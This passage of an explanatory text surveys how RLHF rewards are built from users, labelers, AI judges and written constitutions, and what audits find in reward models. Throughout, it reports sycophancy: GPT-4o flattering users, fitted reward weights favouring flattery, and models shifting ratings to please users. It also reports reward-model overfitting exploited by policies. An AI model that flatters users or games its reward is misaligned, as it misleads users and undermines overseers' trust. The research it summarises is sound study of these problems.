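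The final judgments also didn't come from the users who had written the requests. Besides o3, ten other people each compared answers to 50 of the users' messages, and they preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This suggests that feedback is useful if people point out which step of a solution is wrong, but the users in that experiment were simulated, so it doesn't show that real users give such feedback.

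Follow-up messages could fix the misreading in the earlier staff-list example. If the model sorts the list by role, a customer who meant joining date will probably say so, and the rewrite will follow the customer's reading rather than a labeler's. But people complain more readily than they praise. Suppose the model sorts by role for all 100 customers. The 60 who meant joining date complain, and the other 40 say nothing. The data now contain 60 pairs in favour of joining date and none in favour of role, as if everyone agreed. Training on them would make the model sort by joining date, and then the other 40 would complain. A persona might prevent this if past conversations showed how each customer uses the word, but often they won't.

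### Finding users who choose carefully

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user is in an excellent position to judge but may click at random to get on with the conversation. A developer can test a labeler with questions that have known answers, but can't easily insert such questions into a user's real work.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from two models, one stronger than the other. People who read both answers should usually prefer the stronger model's, while people who click at random will pick it half the time. The probability that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

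1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful choice. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80% of the time and a user with η = 0.5 does so 65% of the time.

Suppose someone picks the stronger model's answer in 36 of 50 comparisons. That record is about 60 times as probable for a careful user as for a random clicker:

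(0.8/0.5)³⁶ × (0.2/0.5)¹⁴ ≈ 60

If half of all users are careful and the rest click at random, there is about a 98% chance that this user is careful. A developer doesn't know these shares in advance, so Cai and Li use an algorithm that starts with a guess about the whole population, uses it to estimate each user's attentiveness, improves the guess using those estimates, and repeats until the numbers settle.

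Users' choices alone aren't enough to estimate both numbers in the formula. A fully attentive user comparing two similar models (μ = 0.6) picks the stronger one 60% of the time, and so does a mostly careless user (η = 0.2) when careful people would always prefer the stronger one (μ = 1). Cai and Li therefore propose having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ, which means outside judges help decide which users to believe.

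The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users, each of whom made 50 comparisons. Removing the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four main tests. Filtering did not change the win rate when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

In these simulations, a reward model made the careful users' choices, so they all had the same preferences, whereas real users' preferences differ. Someone who wants short answers may have good reason to prefer the weaker model's, but the filter would treat that choice as a sign of inattention. Like OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT's labelers, the filter can misclassify disagreement as carelessness. It could remove some ratings that reflect unusual needs along with the random clicks, and direct user ratings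 are valuable because they can record those needs. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account where preferences differ.

### Outside judges and flattery

Meta relied mainly on labelers when it trained characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The researchers tried to predict whether users would continue the conversation, send a heart or thumb, or write feedback, but these signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only two, continuing the conversation and thumbs-up, to help choose example answers for the model to imitate. They made labelers' preferences the primary reward and called the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

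This arrangement gives the developer more control, but it doesn't restore the user's intent. Meta's stated goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. Labelers ranked answers by how engaging they found them. Someone who chats with a character every evening may or may not be glad of it. Ouyang and colleagues' worry about customers' platforms applies here to the developer itself.

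The labelers' preferences also failed as a reward when training optimized too heavily for them. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. In the A/B test, version 12 barely changed how regularly people used the characters and reduced the depth of their engagement by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. Users' behaviour exposed the problem because the model had not trained mainly on it. OpenAI, by contrast, used thumbs feedback as part of both the training and the test.

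Guidelines can tell labelers not to reward flattery, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it told crowdworkers never to reward a falsehood. But labelers may not recognize flattery that takes the form of sympathy. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special role, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

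The researchers separated three things a supportive answer can do: soothe the writer, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorse the writer's account of what happened and who was to blame. The model's answers were more soothing when it played either a friend or a therapist. As a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than it did without a role, while as a therapist it did the opposite. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday out of spite, the friend is more likely to agree and the therapist to mention other explanations.

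Next, 94 American adults judged answers to 30 of the posts. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's answers 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference small enough that the researchers treated the two as equivalent. They also marked which behaviours each answer contained, using definitions adapted for people without training. Two clinically trained raters had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could be from 42% to 75%.

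These results fit the GPT-4o episode, in which users liked a model that validated too much. But the raters were judging answers to other people's posts, as labelers do, so the study is at least as much evidence against relying on untrained labelers as against relying on users. It suggests that people with no stake in a quarrel can still miss much of the endorsement in an answer, even when they have a written definition of endorsement.

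Endorsement isn't always a fault. The writer's sister may have been spiteful, and someone who is venting may only want a friend's agreement. An expert who marks the answer down in that case resists flattery but overrides what the user asked for. The clinically trained raters agreed only moderately on where endorsement occurred (kappa = 0.40), and Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the answers did harm.

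Users who seek support know whether they wanted comfort or a second opinion, but an outsider has to guess. An outsider can more easily notice that the model has accepted one side of a story without question, but only with enough training to look for it. Two language models that applied the researchers' definitions agreed more closely with the experts' average ratings of endorsement (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) than the lay raters did (0.41).

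## Written standards applied by an AI labeler

A language model can apply a developer's written guidelines in place of human labelers. The developer can give this AI labeler the full guidelines for every comparison, so nobody has to remember a long document. But the AI labeler sees the same short prompt that a contractor would have seen, and it has biases from earlier training.

### From a principle to a score

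Suppose a user shares a poem, says they really like it and asks for feedback. The policy writes two reviews. One rates the poem 3 out of 5 and points out a weak ending, while the other rates it 5 and praises everything. The developer gives a language model both reviews and a written principle, such as "choose the more honest answer", and asks which review fits the principle better. The developer then trains a reward model on many such choices, just as it would on human labels.

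Anthropic's researchers introduced this procedure in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where they called their list of principles a constitution. They first had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests using the principles, and trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI labeler compared each pair using a principle drawn at random from the list. The researchers used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept crowdworkers' choices for helpfulness. They trained the reward model on both.

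The researchers used the AI labeler's probability for each answer as the label. If the labeler assigns 90% to the candid review of the poem, the reward model learns the same score difference as if 90 of 100 human labelers had chosen that review. But the 90% is one model's confidence, so a single labeler can affect the reward as much as a large majority of people.

A developer can also have the AI labeler grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each, instead of comparing answers. The reward is then a weighted sum of the grades. A rubric can have effects that its author didn't intend. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes 20 rubrics, each written to make a judge prioritize one value, such as thorough analysis. None mentions sycophancy, but a judge that gives the chosen value too much weight may still favour sycophantic answers.

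### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use this data to train later versions of Claude, so both the labeler and the policy are Claude models.

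OpenAI is less specific about how its Model Spec enters training. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and testing, but also as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people to read and tried to leave out training recipes, because these may change even if the intended behaviour doesn't. In its account of the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI listed adherence to the Spec among the reward signals for ChatGPT's models, but didn't explain how a judge scores responses against such a long document.

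OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug. It also usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec, and OpenAI reports that its newer models do better on them. These tests examine finished models, so if a model flatters users despite a rule against flattery, an outsider would have to examine the reward itself to tell whether it favoured flattery or the model learned it in some other way.

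### A reward model with readable parts

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution into a reward model that people can inspect. They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide the document into sections and write a rubric item for each behaviour a model should or shouldn't engage in. Each item contains a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with a description of each level, and notes for the grader. The rubric has 329 items, about 60% of which concern being helpful or avoiding harm.

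The researchers wanted each item to measure one behaviour in one direction. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so they wrote a separate item for each. They also replaced an item on political balance with two, one for how fully a response argues the left's case and one for the right's. A single item couldn't have distinguished a response that argues neither side from one that argues both, because the two are equally balanced.

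To find badly worded items, the researchers had a smaller model grade the same responses repeatedly and looked for inconsistent scores. The responses came from the helpfulness data that Anthropic's crowdworkers produced in 2022. After revising an item, the researchers checked that it still separated the workers' preferred responses from the rejected ones in the same direction as before. Human choices therefore had a small influence on the rubric, even though one AI model wrote it and others applied it.

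A grader can't detect sycophancy from one response, because a poem the model praises may deserve it. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the grader remove the user's opinion from the prompt and get a new response from the same model. If the model rates the poem 3 without knowing the user's opinion and 5 when told the user likes it, its judgment has moved toward what the user wanted to hear. One item records movement toward the user's wishes, and another, called performative independence, records movement away from them.

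Many of the 329 items seldom applied to the prompts in the experiments, so the researchers worked with 89 that varied enough between responses or that they needed for later changes. The reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β₁·φ₁(x, y) + β₂·φ₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉·φ₈₉(x, y)

where φ₁ to φ₈₉ are the grades on the items and β₁ to β₈₉ their weights.

The weights came from AI labels. The researchers repeated the procedure with Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model received the full constitution, a prompt and several responses, and picked the response that best fit the constitution. The researchers removed that response and asked again until they had a complete ranking. They did this for 800 prompts per model. The same model also graded the responses on the rubric.

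At each step of a ranking, the fitted reward model gives response i a probability of

e^(r_i) / (sum of e^r over the responses that remain)

which is the formula Ziegler and colleagues used for choosing among four summaries, applied again after each removal. Fitting means finding the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. A positive weight on an item means that, with all the other grades equal, responses showing more of that behaviour tended to rank higher.

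### A positive weight on sycophancy

Anthropic explicitly discourages sycophancy in its constitution. But when Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

All three models had the same constitution when they ranked the responses, so the text alone did not determine the weight's sign. The judge is an obvious possible cause, but each model also graded the responses and wrote many of them, and any of these steps could have contributed. Gemma's positive weight may not mean that it favoured flattery itself, because rubric items overlap and a weight fitted alongside 88 others can reflect something else Gemma liked about the same responses. Either way, a policy trained on the reward gains by agreeing with the user. These results are not evidence about Claude, because none of the three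 models is Anthropic's and Anthropic trains Claude with its own methods.

Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could correct it directly. They changed the reward to

r′ = r − b · σ · (sycophancy + performative independence)

where b is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the available responses. The second item belongs in the penalty because a model could otherwise avoid it by contradicting users for the sake of it.

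For each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, the researchers had five reviews, one for each possible rating. They trained the model to imitate the review with the highest reward. They then asked the trained model to rate new texts, once after the user had said they liked the text and once after the user had said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including for written arguments, which were not in the training data. With strong penalties, the gap was smaller than in the other open and commercial models the researchers tested, but it didn't disappear. The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to grading errors, since even a heavy penalty can favour the more sycophantic review if the grader has marked it as the less sycophantic one.

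Gaebler and colleagues also tried to prevent such weights. They refitted the reward model, requiring weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, and left only the two political items unconstrained. The rankings could then determine how much each behaviour counted, but not whether it counted for or against a response. The results were broadly similar to those without the constraint.

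A penalty differs from a sign constraint, as an invented example shows. Suppose the flattering review of the poem has a sycophancy grade of 2 and the candid one has a grade of 0. The flattering review scores 0.7 points on the other items, and the candid one scores 1.0.

| Weight on sycophancy | Candid review | Flattering review |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2, as fitted | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0, the highest a sign constraint allows | 1.0 | 0.7 |
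| −0.3, after subtracting a penalty of 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A small positive weight is enough for the flattering review to win, and the policy would learn only from the winner. The constraint and the penalty both reverse the result. But if the flattering review earned 1.3 points for other qualities, it would still beat the candid review under the constraint (1.3 to 1.0), while the penalty would lower its score to 0.7. The constraint only prevents flattery from raising the reward. Discouraging flattery requires a penalty, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

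The constitution couldn't have settled that amount, because Anthropic's instructions to Claude to be helpful and to avoid harm are compatible with many weights. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weights on four helpfulness items, the trained models fulfilled more of users' requests and also gave more harmful help. A developer could defend several of these tradeoffs between helpfulness and harm as faithful to the text. The text does settle the direction for sycophancy, but Gemma's fitted reward went the opposite way, so someone who had read only the constitution would have predicted the wrong sign.

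The experiment is a limited guide to RLHF because the researchers selected responses from a fixed set, while in reinforcement learning the policy can search for new responses that exploit mistakes in the rubric. They leave open how well their corrections would work against such responses.

### The user behind the prompt

The standard can tell an AI labeler to serve the user's aim, as OpenAI's guidelines told InstructGPT's labelers. One of the rubric's four helpfulness items is engagement with the user's final goals. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its models to respect the intent behind instructions as well as their wording. As an example of a misunderstanding, it describes a user who asks the model to clean up their desktop and loses all their files.

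The AI labeler still has to infer the user's aim from the prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant has access only to the current conversation, which seldom shows the user's underlying goal or how they will use the answer. An AI labeler that reads the same conversation has no more information. If it interprets "seniority" as role, it will prefer the staff list sorted by role, however carefully it applies the standard. Using one model for every comparison may also hide the ambiguity from the developer. One of several contractors might have interpreted the word as joining date and disagreed with the others, but a single model will often interpret it the same way each time.

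In the poem test, the judge's task was easier because the user stated an opinion outright. For the helpfulness tests, Gaebler and colleagues narrowed the task by telling an AI judge to rate how fully a response did what the user asked, and not to speculate about "the requester's deeper motives". This makes ratings more consistent, but a response that does exactly what the user asked and misses what they needed would get the top rating.

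An AI labeler is better placed than InstructGPT's contractors when a customer and an end user want different things, at least if the customer has put its wishes in writing. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, these are:

- Root: fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation, such as those against helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
- System: further rules from OpenAI, which can vary with the product or the user's age.
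- Developer: instructions from customers who build on the API.
- User: instructions from end users.
- Guideline: defaults that give way even to hints, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in 2024, gives the example of a customer who has the model tutor a ninth-grader in algebra and tells it to give hints, not the full solution. The model should follow that instruction even if the student just wants the answer. An AI labeler that applies the Spec should therefore prefer the hint, which probably serves the student better too. For the companion app that earns money from time spent chatting, the same ordering favours the customer over a lonely user unless a higher rule applies. OpenAI justifies giving customers this latitude by expecting those who restrict their users too much to lose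 out to competitors. That may be true of restrictions that users notice, but an app that keeps people talking longer than is good for them might do very well against its competitors.

The problem remains when no customer instruction is visible. OpenAI notes that in API applications, the assistant can't know whether the customer has a separate end user, or what that end user sees.

A rubric also limits which preferences the reward model can learn. Gaebler and colleagues showed this with job recommendations. They took models' choices between a job held mostly by women and one held mostly by men, and changed a growing share of them to match gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and extended it to film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric mostly didn't. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their sex but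 none for which sex benefits, so the reward model could hardly represent the stereotype.

This protection could also exclude something users legitimately want. Suppose no rubric item captures whether a list of science fiction suits someone who has read the famous novels. Even perfect labels from such readers could then affect the reward only through items that happen to correlate with their taste. An ordinary reward model could learn this preference from the labels, as it could learn the stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that the rubric gives no direct control over behaviours it leaves out.

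### Who writes the standard

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. When an AI labeler applies the Spec to a real user's request, it judges the answers by a standard that OpenAI set.

InstructGPT's researchers also set the standard, but part of it existed only in chat-room replies and feedback on individual labels. Outsiders can read and dispute a published document. OpenAI points out that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and that people couldn't debate where a model should refuse if the only rule were to be helpful and safe. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, critics could hold OpenAI to a rule it had already published. OpenAI can also revise a sentence and apply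 the new version to old comparisons without hiring or retraining labelers. Both companies have waived copyright in their documents, so other developers can adopt or change them.

OpenAI has also asked the public what the standard should be. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. They didn't read the Spec itself. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and produced four answers to each, three written to represent different views and one by GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts by personal preference, explained their choices, and wrote their own criteria.

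OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by building an AI labeler, the Model Spec Ranker, which used the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to rank the same answers by the Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

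The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the ranker had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help separate the effect of the training from that of the Spec, because any remaining agreement could not have come from the document.

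OpenAI used two methods to find improvements to the text. In the first, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. Reviewers inside OpenAI then decided which changes to adopt, and were less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority.

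OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, reproduces one of the changes. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content if it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that the content can be about any subject, including a particular politician or party. OpenAI turned down two proposals that had considerable support. It considered political content tailored to narrower audiences too risky because it could enable large-scale targeting. It had no objection in principle to erotica for consenting adults, but wanted more research and safeguards first.

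Participants may not have considered OpenAI's reasons for the two refusals, since they judged single conversations and not the effects of a policy on millions of people. But the refusals also show that, in Coyne's terms, participants' rankings were evidence for the company to weigh and had no authority over it. Participants also judged answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected, so they could report what they liked but not what a prompt's writer had meant. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final wording matched their views.

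Even a text that the public had approved would need interpretation. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs clarifications and rulings. During training, an AI labeler makes so many of these rulings that people can read only a small fraction of them. Gaebler and colleagues discovered what Gemma's rulings had rewarded because their reward model, unlike an ordinary one, had a separate, visible weight for sycophancy.

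## What audits find in trained reward models

Unlike the rubric-based model that Gaebler and colleagues built, an ordinary reward model only returns a number for each prompt and answer. Researchers can still audit it by giving it answers that differ in opinion, value or style and comparing the scores. They then compare the scores with survey responses or users' ratings to see whose preferences they resemble.

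Suppose the prompt is "Do you consider family important?" One answer says family should come first, and the other says friends and work can matter just as much. If the first scores higher, the reward model predicts that most labelers would choose it. The auditor has to keep the answers otherwise alike, because a longer answer may score higher just for its length. An audit doesn't require the labels or the guidelines, so it also works on models whose developers haven't published them.

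### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven reward models that anyone can download. The main yardstick was OpinionQA, a dataset from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, which records how 60 demographic groups answered 493 questions. Elle had each reward model score every answer option and converted the scores into percentages with the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for choosing among four summaries. The percentages can then stand beside those of a real poll. For a question with N options in a natural order, the alignment between the two is

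1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps along the scale that respondents would have to move for the percentages to match. Elle averaged this over all the questions. Identical percentages give 1, and complete disagreement at opposite ends of the scale gives 0.

The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 on data from PRISM, where Elle used a different measure of distance. But the reward models ranked the groups in OpinionQA in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They aligned best with people from the American South who had little formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lowest.

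If labels alone determined these results, one might expect a different order, because about nine in ten of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey had a university degree. However, Elle's seven models came from other developers, who may have used quite different labelers.

The measure itself may explain part of the order. One survey question asked how likely it was that robots or computers would do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Suppose a reward model scores all four options equally, so each gets 25%, and we compare it with two invented groups.

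| Group | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.93 |
| United | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.65 |

A reward model with no view on robots would appear to share the opinions of a group that is divided about them. People with strong religious or political convictions may answer many questions more uniformly than others, which would put them near the bottom of the ranking whatever the labelers thought. Elle's statistical tests show that the differences between groups are too large to be due to chance, but they don't rule out this explanation. Comparing every group with a hypothetical model that scores all options equally would show how much of the ranking this explanation accounts for.

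People who hold an opinion don't necessarily want a chatbot to express it. PRISM's participants cared much more about factual answers than about answers that reflected their own values. An audit of opinions can therefore find a mismatch between a model and a group whose members would be happy with the model's answers.

Elle also tried telling the reward models whom to represent. Each prompt contained a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey-style question about the person with its answer filled in. The effects were small, between 0.064 and 0.148 on a standard scale, and in most cases the unprompted model matched the group better. A developer who wants one reward model to serve several groups probably can't just name the group in the prompt, at least with models like those Elle tested in 2024.

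The models differed even where most guidelines would presumably agree. In one test question, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of an explosion, and the reward model scores possible answers about who planted the bomb. The sensible answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Beaver never gave its highest score to that kind of answer, while a small model from the OpenAssistant project strongly favoured it.

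### Following a described user

Newer systems might make better use of a user profile. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two trained reward models and four general language models acting as AI labelers. They created 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries, with 16 sets of style preferences. For example, one user might be religious and like short, warm answers that are easy to read.

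GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that leaned toward opposite values, then rewrote them in different styles. The researchers had specified each user's preferences, so they knew which answer counted as correct. There were 165,888 comparisons.

With the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best judge chose correctly less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given those statements. Still, the gap suggests that the judges' main difficulty was finding the relevant statements in the full profile.

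In one example, the user's profile included the statement that God was not important in their life. GPT-4.1 Mini chose a faith-affirming answer when it judged directly, but chose the secular alternative after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning before judging raised that model's accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points when it had information about values, but didn't help two of the other three language models.

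The judges also gave more weight to style than to values. When one answer fit the user's values and the other fit their preferred style, the judges chose the one with the right style about two times in three, an average margin of 33 percentage points. The profile didn't rank the two, so this isn't strictly an error. But a religious user who likes brief answers would probably prefer a long answer that takes their faith seriously to a short one that dismisses it.

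When given no profile, the judges leaned toward secular answers and, less strongly, toward self-expression, which here means putting quality of life ahead of physical and economic security. Most also favoured long, cold and difficult text. About 54% of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents whom Ghate and colleagues classified had traditional rather than secular values, so the judges' secular default differed from the majority's values.

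This is hard to reconcile with Elle's finding that reward models best matched less-educated people from the South, a comparatively religious part of the United States. The studies used different models, and Elle scored survey options instead of full answers. Ghate and colleagues' result is better evidence of a preference for one side, because a model with no preference would choose each side about half the time. GPT-4o may have written more convincing answers for the secular side, although human checkers considered 98.6% of the material they reviewed valid. Neither study collected the survey respondents' own preferences among chatbot answers.

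### Users and reward models on refusals

The most direct comparison is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which people and reward models judged the same five ways of responding to a request. The 480 human participants, all in the United States, read requests that sounded harmless, together with a motive. Someone asking how to light a fire without matches, for example, might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. Each participant rated eight responses on several 7-point scales.

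The table shows how many points each type of refusal took off satisfaction, compared with full compliance under the same motive. The figures follow from Zheng and colleagues' published coefficients.

| Response | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance: general information without usable details | −1.56 | −1.25 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.16 | −2.21 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −3.01 | −2.47 |
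| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −2.95 |

People liked full compliance best under either motive, then partial compliance, and liked a direct refusal least. (Zheng and colleagues conclude that refusals bothered people with malicious motives more, but these averages point the other way. Their regression includes a variable for whether the response suited the motive. Since the motive and the response together determine that variable, its coefficient and the related ones can't be interpreted separately.)

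The researchers then had five reward models and GPT-4o score the five kinds of response, with and without the motive in the prompt. For the harmless-sounding requests, a malicious motive reversed most reward models' rankings, from favouring full and partial compliance to favouring direct refusals and refusals with an explanation. On a second set of requests, which sounded harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

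Human and reward-model rankings of refusals differed most clearly over partial compliance. People preferred it to every other kind of refusal, but Zheng and colleagues report that reward models often ranked it last. Several reward models ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious, though people liked it least. Training a policy on such scores would discourage partial compliance, even though users mind it less than other refusals.

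For malicious requests, the developer may have intended the reward model's preferences to differ from the user's. A labeler who puts harmlessness first should rate a refusal above instructions for destroying evidence, even if the user would be dissatisfied. But putting harmlessness first doesn't explain why a direct refusal should score higher than a vague answer that also withholds the dangerous details.

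One possible reason is honesty. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and it never mentions what it leaves out. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with reasons. It scored 0.94 points below full compliance, while the refusal scored 1.10 points below. Participants saw only one response to each request, so they had little chance to notice the missing details. A labeler comparing the vague response with a full answer would see what was missing and might reasonably mark it down. The reward model's ranking would then reflect something that users would also care about if they knew.

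The participants were also only playing the role of users. They hadn't written the requests, didn't need a fire, and may not have stayed in role, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Their ratings are closer to an end user's than most audit ratings are, but someone actually camping in the rain without matches might have been less forgiving of a vague answer.

### A separate reward model for each rater

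A difference between a reward model's preferences and users' preferences doesn't prove that the model learned its preferences from its labelers. The direct test is to train several reward models on different people's judgments of the same answers. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 research ideas that language models wrote in response to 400 real requests.

Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it. Three language models also gave each idea seven scores, for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. A separate reward model was trained for each of the five raters, using the same base model, Qwen3.8-27B, and 320 of the requests. Each reward model was then tested on how often it ordered pairs of ideas from the other 80 requests the same way as each rater.

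| Rater | Own reward model | Best of the others | Worst of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.35% | 76.81% | 59.92% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.90% | 91.26% | 60.28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.74% | 90.71% | 60.00% |
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.56% | 74.67% | 54.44% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 79.96% | 74.64% | 45.81% |

The reward model trained on a rater's own scores predicted that rater's judgments best. The model trained on Haiku's scores predicted the second PhD researcher's judgments correctly less than half the time.

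The fairest comparisons are within the group of people and within the group of language models. Reward models trained on the language models' scores also received a review of the relevant literature, while those trained on the people's ratings did not. Within the groups, some leads are tiny, such as 0.54 percentage points for Terra. But the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. If the reward models within a group were interchangeable, the chance of all five raters' own models coming first would be roughly

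(1/3)³ × (1/2)² = 1/108

treating the five results as independent.

This is good evidence that a reward model learns its rater. Within each group, the starting model, the ideas and the input format were the same. Only the ratings differed, so they must account for any systematic difference in the scores. The small leads also show how closely similar raters agree. A reward model trained on Haiku's scores predicted Gemini's scores almost as well as one trained on Gemini's own, so a developer who replaced one of these AI labelers with the other would get nearly the same reward model.

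The PhD researchers rated ideas for other people's projects according to their own taste in research. Their reward models learned that taste, and nobody knows how well it matches the taste of the people who wanted the ideas. InstructGPT's labelers also rated responses to other people's requests, but OpenAI had told them to infer what the customer wanted.

Gu and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies. Each of the three language models preferred ideas from the policy trained for it, choosing them in at least 19 of 30 comparisons with each rival policy. The two PhD researchers compared their own policies only with GPT-4.1 and preferred them in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, results that could easily occur by chance.

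The full training procedure combined the rater's reward model with separate quality checks. Terra preferred the resulting ideas to those from a policy trained without Terra's reward model in 51 of 76 comparisons, so the reward model had contributed something Terra liked. But when the researchers removed the quality checks and relied mainly on Terra's reward model, Terra preferred the full version in 69 of 76 comparisons. The reward model could predict Terra's judgments of existing ideas, but a policy optimized for its scores found ideas that scored well and that Terra didn't particularly like.

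### The same labels on different base models

All five of these reward models came from the same language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the starting model changes. They first compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Several of the same researchers had introduced this method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). In that study, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama favored versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

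For the larger study, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. They looked at words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

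The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. If the values followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Both kinds of reward model had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was wider for those based on Gemma. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

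The researchers found the same pattern in the language models before they were turned into reward models. When they calculated how likely Gemma and Llama were to produce each word, Llama again leaned toward agency and Gemma toward communion, both in the pretrained versions and in those trained to follow instructions.

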